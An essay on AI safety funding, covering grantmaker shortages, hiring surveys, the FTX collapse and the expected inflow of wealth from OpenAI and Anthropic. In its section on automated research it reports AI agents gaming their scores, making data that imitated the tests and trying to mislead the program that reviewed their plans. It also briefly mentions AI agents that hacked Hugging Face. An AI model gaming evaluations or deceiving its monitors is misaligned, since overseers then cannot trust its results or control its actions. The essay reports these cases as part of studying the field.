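| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $40 million planned | No figure | No figure | None |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | Over 800 | 60 | 41 shortlisted proposals failed, reasons unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $5 million per project | No figure | Due in summer 2026 | None |
| Schmidt Sciences and Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | Up to $1 million per project | No figure | Due in autumn 2026 | None |
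| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $35 million | No figure | No figure | An assessor's account of the round |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 | About $5 million for AI safety | No figure | 135 | Anonymised examples from various years |

### One assessor in 2021, 2024 and 2025

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has been a temporary assessor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, and he compares the rounds in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). In 2021 he struggled to find applications worth funding. In 2024 he found plenty, and in 2025 he found even more, many from organisations that were "growing beyond our ability to support them".

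The same person judged all three rounds, so differences between assessors can't explain the change. His standards may have shifted, though, and the supply of money from other funders changed. In 2021 FTX had not yet collapsed, and other donors may already have funded the strongest applicants. By 2024 some organisations could no longer get money from Good Ventures and had to look elsewhere. The later rounds could therefore have contained better applications even if the field had no more good projects than before. Either way, another dollar for the fund would have bought more in 2025 than in 2021.

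Mowshowitz warns that assessors have very little time. He worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't investigate every promising application in depth, so he relied partly on rules of thumb. He also gave low priority to training programmes and to groups that mainly support other groups, because he expected other assessors to favour them. An assessor with different priorities might have found a different number of good applications. The fund's recommendations also rose from $35 million in 2025 to $63 million in 2026, so its next dollar may already buy less than it did when he wrote.

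### Criticisms of how grantmakers work

Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers partly because it chooses to keep its hiring standards high. When it offered Mendel his job, he was the only candidate left. In late 2025 the team wanted three or four more people and wasn't sure it would find them. Mendel expected the team to lower its standards slightly but feared that lowering them much further would do lasting harm, and he acknowledged that this might be the wrong trade-off.

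In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Scott Alexander objected that urgent appeals for grantmakers lead thousands of clever people to apply for jobs that almost none of them will get. Muehlhauser answered that his team had hired several people early in their careers, some straight from university. Another reader pointed out that they had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

Part-time grantmaking might attract people who would turn down a permanent job. The commenter who criticised Coefficient Giving's technical judgement sent it a list of about ten people he would trust to choose grants. Many didn't want to give up research entirely but were interested in recommending grants on the side. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses temporary assessors, but Muehlhauser doubts they would always make the same choices with more time and information. As far as he knows, they also only respond to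 applications. Recruiting founders for new projects, as his own team does, takes far longer. Even so, part-time assessors could work through the proposals already waiting, leaving permanent staff more time to recruit founders.

A shortage of expertise also affects which projects get money. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It also set a higher bar for some topics, including entirely new approaches to making superintelligent systems safe. Mendel concedes that when his team neglects an area, it is often because nobody has the time to think about it or the knowledge to tell good proposals from bad. Researchers in such an area can go unfunded even when the funder has plenty of money.

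Funders and applicants also duplicate work. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, each funder assesses the field separately, and each applicant makes the same pitch to every funder. The project's founders want to put this information in a shared public database. They claim that the field lacks grantmakers more than money. This claim favors their product, but Coefficient Giving's staff say the same.

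Most calls expect one person to spot a problem, design a project and offer to run it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, separates these tasks. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, whether or not the writer wants to carry it out, then helps to find a leader and connects the project with donors. A funder can use this method to learn whether it lacks ideas or people to lead projects.

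Mowshowitz objects to asking only what one more dollar would do. If donors pay only for work that would otherwise stop, an organisation has a reason to spend its money on less important work and leave its most valuable project unfunded, because if it funded that project first it would appear to need nothing. He also thinks repeated fundraising distracts researchers and pushes them towards projects that are easy to explain to donors, so he favours unconditional grants to people with a strong record.

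### What data on rejected proposals would show

Large numbers of rejections don't prove a shortage of money. Writing 300 words takes little time, so a call can attract many weak applications, and a funder that advertises more effectively will reject more of them. Some people submit the same project to several funders, so a project can be rejected four times and still go ahead with a fifth funder's money. Training fellowships also turn away most of their applicants, in part because they have few mentors. Despite its large budget, Coefficient Giving expects to reject many proposals, "even good ones", so that it can concentrate on its most important projects.

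Funders could make their rejections much more informative by publishing a reason for each one. A proposal may have been outside the scope of the call, not good enough, submitted after the money ran out, or not yet reviewed when the round closed. Only a good proposal that arrived after the money ran out is evidence of a funding constraint. A reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each organisation both had considered, so that the fund's assessors would know whether a gap was worth filling.

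A second review would help show whether a hurried first review overlooked good proposals. Suppose new reviewers read a random 50 of the roughly 700 proposals that missed the Alignment Project's shortlist and found five worth funding. That would suggest about 70 good proposals among the 700. Funding them at the programme's average grant would cost about £31 million, more than the entire first round. If the reviewers found none, there could still be as many as about 40, because a sample of 50 can miss a small group. But the case that the programme left a lot of good work unfunded would be much weaker.

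Funders could contact rejected applicants a year later. If most had found money elsewhere and done the work anyway, another dollar in that call would have added little. The most useful comparison would be between the few lowest-ranked projects that received grants and the few highest-ranked ones that did not, since reviewers thought them almost equally good. Differences in what the two groups produced would show fairly directly what the money had bought.

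## Surveys and interviews: money or people

Several groups have asked employers why organisations that already have money still struggle to grow, which grant records don't explain. The most detailed answers come from MATS, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They worked at think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits and government bodies, and he asked them which staff they needed, what made hiring difficult and which skills applicants lacked.

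A major obstacle at technical organisations was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Even with money available, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and they trust a recommendation from a researcher they know more than publications or interviews. Some larger organisations had room to grow, but their own limits on staff numbers stopped them.

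Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, and it doesn't give the number of interviewees who named each problem. MATS chose organisations it already knew, and asking them about hiring made answers about people more likely. MATS also has an interest in the results, since it trains researchers and asks for donations at the end of the report. But its main finding is more believable because it weakens the case for training new researchers, who are less useful if nobody has time to supervise them.

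### Other surveys of employers

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on an 80,000 Hours survey of people who run organisations in the field. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and cared about the risks.

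Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, spoke with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They concluded that the hardest people to find were founders, communications staff and "generalists" who can manage people and projects. In their experience, a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research job often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are qualified.

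| Source | People consulted | Hardest to find | Related service it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 23 | Senior researchers who can supervise | Research fellowship |
| Barnes | 38 | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience | Job board and careers advice |
| BlueDot | More than 10 | People who can lead work independently | Introductory courses |
| Kairos and Constellation | About 30 | Generalists and founders | Residency for generalists |

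Each of these groups has a reason to emphasise a shortage of people. Kairos and Constellation, for example, wrote "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people" in a post advertising their new residency. The answers agree, though, that employers mostly want people who can take charge of something, and none of the four sources reports a lack of beginners.

An April 2026 review of hiring documents reached a similar conclusion. It found too few senior researchers, research managers, senior operations staff, security specialists, grant evaluators and people who combine technical and policy skills. The reviewer also suspected a shortage of founders but found only anecdotal evidence, and knew of no start-up programme that had reported too few promising founders.

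The reviewer also warned that almost no current information about hiring at policy organisations was public. The fullest account dated from 2023, and some newer evidence was unpublished. Teichman interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work, so his report doesn't fill the gap. The reviewer had been in the field for only four months. The review relied heavily on a few prolific sources, including MATS, so its agreement with MATS is not independent confirmation.

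### Rejected applicants and unfilled jobs

Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the 1,100 people counted in the whole field in September 2025. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 new fellows did the same, the field would need jobs for 1,600 more people, which would more than double its September 2025 size.

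Even so, fellowships reject most applicants. The April 2026 review reported acceptance rates below 3% at many programmes, based on the reviewer's unpublished research. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. Of the 373 people who chose technical governance as one of their subjects, 20 received an offer.

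Applicants rejected by a programme with a 3% acceptance rate may still get into another. Someone who applied to ten such programmes would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. But the decisions are correlated because the programmes look for similar things, so strong applicants get several offers and weak ones get none. Some people also take one fellowship after another, so 2,000 places produce fewer than 2,000 new researchers.

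Suppose an organisation has money for ten new researchers but only one senior researcher, who can supervise three. If 300 people apply and 20 of them are good, it will hire three, reject 17 good applicants and keep looking for another supervisor. More money for junior salaries wouldn't help. A second supervisor would let it hire three more of the same applicants.

Poor hiring methods could explain some of the unfilled jobs too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 2026 interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the employers' side. One organisation received 670 applications for one job. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some applicants found that employers would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person.

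One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per hiring round who looked ready to advance, which suggests a shortage of jobs. But another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most interviewees had responded to an earlier article about the same problem, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part.

Employers may also overlook the experience they say they need. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Yet Barnes lists policy experience among the hardest things to find, and Teichman's interviewees wanted people who had worked in government.

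### Which shortages money can fix

BlueDot says the employers it spoke with have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of big technology companies. If one of these employers can't fill a job, that shows only that nobody suitable will take it at the salary offered. None of the four surveys gives a salary that would attract suitable people to the unfilled jobs. Some of the talent shortage that employers report could therefore be a shortage of money for salaries.

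Donors can also fund training. In autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals and travel (MATS 2026). The stipend and computing come to about $30,000 per fellow. That summer, MATS put 63 applicants on a waiting list after mentors ranked them. Stipends and computing for all 63 would have cost about $1.9 million, or 0.1% of what Manifund expects philanthropists to give in 2026.

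With so much money available elsewhere, mentors' time is more likely than stipends to limit the number of places. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, but it planned to accept only 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme. If many of the others were good enough to supervise, more money for staff and office space could have created more places. If not, good supervisors are scarce despite the number of volunteers.

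Organisations can also use money to free up their existing supervisors by hiring research managers. A research manager can help juniors plan their work and solve everyday problems, which leaves senior researchers more time for scientific questions. The April 2026 review pointed out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. Organisations could therefore try to recruit managers from other fields, though many of them would still have to learn about AI safety.

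The usual reply is that more money cannot give people ten years of experience in one year. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* lists communications, information security and complex management as skills that take years of practice. Teichman's interviewees had particular trouble finding people with "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and plan projects without constant guidance.

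This reply is strongest for technical research. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey thought that one to three years of policy experience was plenty for someone to become useful in policy. For many other jobs outside technical research, they thought a talented person might need only a short course or fellowship to learn enough about AI. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, by a grantmaker, likewise argues that a three-month fellowship can make a huge difference to a career. The grantmaker's main example is their own start in the field, an encouraging case that can't show how often fellowships have this effect.

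Employers can also recruit people with experience from other fields. The professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had an average of 15 years' experience. Three had received grants or paid fellowships to support their move. Seven no longer thought they could sustain the effort, partly because of the cost and partly because they couldn't tell whether they had any chance of a job. Paying such people while they learn about AI safety could produce senior staff much faster than training students. But a grant is wasted if employers still don't trust experience from outside the field.

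Some policy jobs have requirements that employers can't remove by paying more. Governments may require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and staff may have to live in Washington or Brussels. At least a few policy fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for, which suggests that they lacked suitable applicants rather than money.

### Organisations that the surveys miss

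The employers in these surveys had enough money to operate and, in most cases, to hire. The surveys missed projects that closed because their grants ended and projects whose founders never got a first grant, since neither had a hiring manager to interview. The surveys would therefore understate a shortage of money even if every respondent answered honestly.

The same problem exists inside organisations that have funding. An employer usually advertises a job only after finding the money for it. If an organisation wanted ten new staff but could afford only five, its hiring manager would report trouble filling five jobs, and the other five would never be advertised.

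A few surveys have asked about money directly, but they are small. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered both funding and hiring needs in the effective altruism movement, which includes much more than AI safety. Its 25 respondents came from a meeting of the movement's leaders. A shorter version for other organisations got seven responses. Funding has also changed too much since 2024 for the answers to describe the field now.

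A better survey would include people whose grant applications were rejected and ask everyone what they would do with another $500,000. It would also ask employers whether they could fill their vacancies by paying 50% more. If most employers said no, a lack of money would be a much weaker explanation for the shortage of people.

### Using AI instead of staff

If AI systems could do safety research, donors could buy more of it without waiting for people to gain experience. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Anthropic first published the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate because the results apply only to problems researchers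 already know how to measure.

For each problem, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small AI model. Each agent read published research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents used one another's results to plan their next attempts, but they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

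The agents reduced all ten problems. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic had earlier found that agents outperformed human researchers on one other problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic sells the models that did the work, so independent replications would be useful. Chen and colleagues have released their code, which makes replication easier.

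To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, but the comparison was uneven because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human proposals. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the single best human proposal.

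Starting from a researcher's proposal didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that did so went about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But every run drew on published human research. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. The experiment therefore shows that agents can develop existing ideas without much guidance, but not that they could have produced those ideas themselves.

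An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. A full run uses five agents for up to 48 hours, so it costs up to $960. If renting a chip costs $4 an hour, training 150 models for half an hour each adds $300. The whole search would then cost about as much as one researcher's eight-hour day. This estimate leaves out the cost of scoring and of the people who built the system and checked that the tests measured the right things.

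People also had to guard against cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents made training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a system that tried harder might succeed.

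In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The agent was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced these numbers, so they are not fully comparable. The audit also covered only the ten problems, while a released model has to behave well in many other situations.

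*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that using this approach more widely could lead developers to wrongly conclude that a new model is safe. Much alignment research involves questions that people find hard to judge. If AI agents make systematic mistakes on them, neither people nor other agents may notice. This could happen even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty because their tests could rank the methods automatically. Without such tests, people would have to read about each method to judge it. At half an hour each, 1,601 methods would take one person 20 weeks. More computing would produce more methods and add to that person's backlog.

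Money can probably replace some staff on problems that have good tests. At $4 an hour, $1 million would pay for 250,000 hours of work by an AI agent, not counting the cost of training and testing models. Using agents would greatly increase how much the field could spend in a year, which helps explain why Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, plans to automate research. But companies would probably pay for some of this work anyway.

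Cheap AI labour could make senior researchers even more valuable on problems that lack good tests. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI agents than beginners, who often accept bad code because they can't recognise it. They expected organisations to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Training more people for that work could therefore become a poor use of money before today's fellows are ready to supervise anyone. Paying experienced researchers to design tests for rare or newly discovered problems would be more useful, because agents can't use tests to improve a model's behaviour until someone has found a way to measure it.

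## Sudden changes in funding: the 2022 collapse and the 2026 inflow

Sudden changes in funding give some idea of what people do with more or less money, whereas surveys record what they think they would do. Funding has changed suddenly twice in recent years, while the researchers and their ideas stayed much the same. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed, and the field lost one of its two largest donors. In 2026 funders began to spend faster, partly because they expected new fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither event is a clean experiment, but the first gives some idea of what work stops when a donor disappears, and the second of what funders do when they expect more money than they can easily give away.

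### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its causes. The fund had only a handful of staff and distributed the money partly by giving budgets to outsiders, called regrantors, who could recommend grants with much less review than a large foundation normally requires.

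Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, by comparison, made $40 million in grants in all of 2024. A funder with few employees can evidently spend quickly if it lets other people choose the grants and accepts some bad ones. It is hard to judge how good the Future Fund's choices were because many of the projects had barely started when the money stopped.

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The staff warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, which hurt organisations that had planned around the money. Grantees that had already been paid also risked losing the money, because American bankruptcy law lets the people who wind up a failed company try to recover payments it made before it failed, so that its creditors get more. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed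 to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX that year.

The biggest loss in the 2022 collapse was uncommitted money, since Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of the wealth in Cook and Corlouer's model.

Losing a donor can leave a field worse off than if the donor had never come. Suppose existing donors pay for $100 million of work a year. A new donor adds $100 million, organisations hire, and the field's costs rise to $160 million a year before the new donor disappears. The remaining donors still give $100 million, so organisations must find another $60 million or cut work. Projects that would have received grants a year earlier are rejected, even though they are no worse than before.

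Open Philanthropy paused most of its new grants for work on the long-term future in November 2022, and set a higher bar when it resumed in early 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund was asking the public for money later that year. Some people had left good jobs in 2022 to start safety projects and now had to compete with each other for grants. There may have been hundreds of them, but that is a guess.

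The collapse of FTX can't explain all of this. Shares in Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, so the field's other large donor also became much poorer. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and drew many more people towards AI safety. Both would have made grants harder to get even if FTX had survived.

The events of 2023 are still good evidence that a lack of money limited some projects that year, particularly small and new ones. But the shortage was uneven and didn't last. Coefficient Giving says it had money in 2024 that it was too slow to spend.

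### The OpenAI Foundation's promises

The new money comes from two companies, in very different ways. The OpenAI Foundation is a single institution with a stake in OpenAI that the company valued at $130 billion in October 2025, when it settled its new structure with regulators. The foundation committed $25 billion to good causes at the same time but gave no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants "over the next year".

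Even the deadline for the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is unclear. A year from March 2026 ends in March 2027, but Manifund understood the plan as $1 billion within 2026. Either would be a large change for an organisation with little recent experience of grantmaking. OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024 and announced $40.5 million for community groups in December 2025. Inside Philanthropy reported that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by September 2026.

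Most of the foundation's announced causes are outside AI safety. WTOP lists life sciences and health, the effects of AI on jobs and the economy, and mental health, especially children's. The programme closest to safety research is "AI resilience", for which Manifund expects about $250 million in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation could give much more without its assets shrinking. One billion dollars is less than 1% of its $130 billion stake. American private foundations must normally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion on a stake this size. The foundation is exempt because it counts as a public charity, though Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation.

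### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's money belongs mostly to individuals. At the listing price, 80% of the seven founders' equity was worth $112 billion, so together they owned $140 billion, or a little over 9% of the company. Their public pledge to donate that 80% is not legally binding, so no charity could sue a founder who gave less. The founders can also choose any cause. KSL reports that the US Treasury Secretary expected at least one of them to donate soon to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

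In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the pledged 80% was worth about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* By November, the rising share price had almost tripled that value without any founder promising more, and a fall in the price would reduce it.

Anthropic also has about 5,300 employees, many of whom became rich on paper when it went public. Most of this wealth can't reach charities yet, because many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Companies that go public usually impose such a "lock-up", often for about six months, to prevent a rush of sales from pushing down the price.

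An employee who wanted to give sooner could donate cash, but donating shares that have risen in value avoids the capital gains tax on a sale, and Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. In February the company did let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, but buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers.

Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund is separate from these gifts. The company has only said that it plans to set aside 5% of its shares for the fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation.

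### Spent, committed, pledged and projected

The largest number in circulation is a projection from a widely read May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two companies' listings would create about $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion. When Smith (2026) asked Berger to describe American philanthropy after both listings, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he rounded this to "$40-ish billion."

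That figure covers all charitable causes. It is less than a tenth of what Americans already give to charity, but about 20 times what Manifund expects the AI safety field to receive in 2026. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field's funding would roughly double.

| Money | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation grants up to September 2026 | Nearly $200 million | Paid out | All its programmes |
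| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $108 million | Committed | AI safety |
| Further money for Resolution | $52 million | Committed, with conditions | AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation, March 2026 | $1 billion in a year | Pledged | All its programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion | Pledged without a date | All its programmes |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged, not binding | Each founder's choice |
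| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the listing valuation | Planned | Excludes lobbying and political gifts |
| All new AI wealth | $37–40 billion a year | Projected | Every cause |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The projection for all AI wealth already includes the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors, and the foundation's $1 billion probably counts towards its $25 billion.

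The projection depends heavily on the spending rate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger debated it with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who studies philanthropy. Reich said that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year on $400 billion. Those rates aren't quite comparable with Ransohoff's 10%, because they appear to describe giving out of people's whole wealth, while the 10% is a share of money already set aside for charity. At the 5% that private foundations must pay out, the total would be $20 billion a year.

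Reich's other worry is the donor-advised fund, an account that gives donors an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for passing the money on to a charity. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, far more than private foundations. Reich accepted that the industry reports roughly this figure, but pointed out that it doesn't publish results for each account. If ten accounts are the same size, the average payout is 20% even when two donors empty their accounts and the other eight give nothing that year. Busy employees in their thirties could easily be among the donors who give nothing.

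Berger said that the range of outcomes was much wider than a single estimate suggests, and that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much of the money it would direct. He thought the estimate was reasonable as a rough order of magnitude, but $4 billion and $40 billion are only one order of magnitude apart.

### What Coefficient Giving did before the money came

Most of the growth in 2026 did not depend on Anthropic's listing. Manifund expects AI safety grants to rise by $1.3 billion between 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, which still draws mainly on Moskovitz's older fortune, accounts for nearly half of that increase, and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for about a fifth.

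Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster because it thinks that AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within a few years, and because it wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire, plan and train managers, so a group that starts growing in 2026 can make good use of a large donation in 2028 that would overwhelm a group that was still small. The funder therefore expects money to be worth more to organisations now than in two years.

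Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, follows this reasoning. Resolution, a research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and formerly called Sequent, wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

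This structure is sensible because it's uncertain how much money Resolution can use well. If Resolution finds excellent people, it can grow without spending months on another application. If it can't, part of the money may remain available for other work. The base also includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so Resolution will take on a little of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking.

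Resolution says the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Such speed would have greatly helped groups that lost their funding in 2022, but it leaves little time to test a plan of this size. Resolution will start with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, so it will depend on one donor as heavily as some of the Future Fund's grantees did. It hopes to attract other funders once it has results.

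Redwood Research has grown similarly. Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to study how its AI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger told Smith that such expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. It also took years to build, which supports the case for funding these groups before anyone needs them.

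### Project Tailwind's search for founders

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a call for people to start new organisations, named Project Tailwind. Founders can request $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months, and $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention grants of $20 million to more than $200 million for exceptional teams or organisations with a strong record. The smallest grants are open to individuals who have not yet registered an organisation.

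Coefficient Giving seeks out founders as well as taking applications. Its *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and describes talent scouts, a bounty for referring a successful founder, direct approaches to candidates, and events where they can pitch.

Coefficient Giving's offer of $20 million to strangers, with a reward for anyone who introduces them, is strong evidence that it has more money than good proposals for new organisations, at least in the areas it wants to support. The offer is better evidence than a funder's statement alone, because an organisation that was short of money would not make such an offer.

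It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole. An established group may still lack a donor because Coefficient Giving doesn't want to fund its kind of work or hasn't had time to review it. Tailwind's rules suggest that its team is short of time. The team doesn't expect to answer every submission, filters out proposals that its systems judge to be AI-written, and may close the call if too many arrive, so some good founders could get no reply.

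The scheme could also show how much of the talent shortage is about pay. Coefficient Giving invites founders to budget for competitive salaries and says that pay is "usually a solvable problem". If generous offers attract many capable people, part of the apparent shortage was a lack of money for salaries. If few apply even then, founders really are scarce. To show this, Coefficient Giving would need to publish how many people applied, how many were good enough and what they did before, since a founder who leaves another safety organisation adds less than one who leaves an AI company.

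Anthropic's listing might bring in founders as well as donors. Coefficient Giving thinks that many staff at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and in spring 2027 some of them will be able to sell enough shares that they no longer need a large salary. However, Anthropic may offer its best people more shares to stay.

### Whether to give before the inflow

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project on detecting new pandemics at the nonprofit SecureBio, argued that donors should give before Anthropic's money arrives. He reasoned that if a charity will soon have many rich supporters, each dollar helps it more now, while some of its good work is still unfunded. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Kaufman expected to apply this reasoning to his own donations.

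A donor who invests $10,000 at 8% a year has about $11,700 after two years. Waiting is better only if a dollar given then does at least 86% as much good as a dollar given now. If new donors fund the best projects in the meantime and the next dollar does only half as much good, the $11,700 does about as much good as $5,800 given today.

The result changes if the new donors don't arrive or prefer other causes, and it also depends on where the early gift goes. Coefficient Giving already had more money than it could place in 2026, so an extra $10,000 would have gained little from arriving early. The argument is strongest for a small project that is ready to start and that large funders have not noticed. Later donors will probably choose mostly among organisations that already exist, so a modest early grant can determine what they are able to support. Donors without cash can sometimes borrow against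 later gifts, or swap with another donor, who gives to AI safety now in return for a promise to support that donor's favourite global health charity in 2028.

Others think that money will soon matter less than judgement. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) expected the field's few dozen grantmakers to soon direct over $1 billion a year, and possibly several billion.

Under that pressure, grantmakers may copy one another, because it feels safe to support projects that respected funders already back. They may also prefer polished proposals to strange but promising ones, and the best researchers may spend much of their time talking to donors. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step".

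Reich thinks new donors will find this harder than most. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be highly effective, want to spend it all in their lifetimes and don't want to employ a large staff. He thinks they can usually have two of the three. They could hand the money to a specialist such as Coefficient Giving, but if most of them did, the field would depend even more on one organisation's judgement. Berger expected well under half of the new money to be given on the advice of organisations like his, since roughly half belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions.

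The shortage of judgement is consistent with Kaufman's argument, since it is one reason to expect later dollars to do less good. Because of this shortage, early donors should also fund ways to choose grants well, for example by training grantmakers, giving small budgets to specialists in neglected subjects, or publishing reviews of which grants failed. The Future Fund's regrantors showed that outsiders can move money quickly, but the fund closed so soon that it left much less evidence about whether they chose well.

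Some other donors accept that a lot of money is coming but expect it to arrive slowly and unevenly. So far they have been right about the speed. A year after the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion, it had paid out less than 1% of it, and most Anthropic employees still can't give away their shares. New foundations also have to hire staff and choose their causes, and they may begin with subjects such as health, where they can support large, established charities.

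On this view, a small safety organisation could run out of money in early 2027 while newspapers report that the field is rich. Existing donors might make this worse by cutting their support too soon because they expect others to take over. This is the best argument for giving early, because a grant that covers the gap is useful whether $4 billion or $40 billion a year follows.

### Dependence on the value of AI companies

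The field's next donors own shares whose price depends on the success of AI. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for more independent groups like Redwood, which investigate AI companies, depends on those same companies' share prices. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the founders' pledge would shrink to $56 billion, and the employees' donations and the planned Public Benefit Fund would shrink too.

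The argument applies more to future money than to the grants that paid for Redwood's investigation. Coefficient Giving made those grants, mostly from a fortune that began with Facebook. That fortune is also tied to AI, because Meta is one of the biggest spenders on AI. In 2022 the field's two main donors both lost money, even though one had made his fortune in cryptocurrency and the other in social media. Donors who all own AI shares would be even more likely to lose money together.

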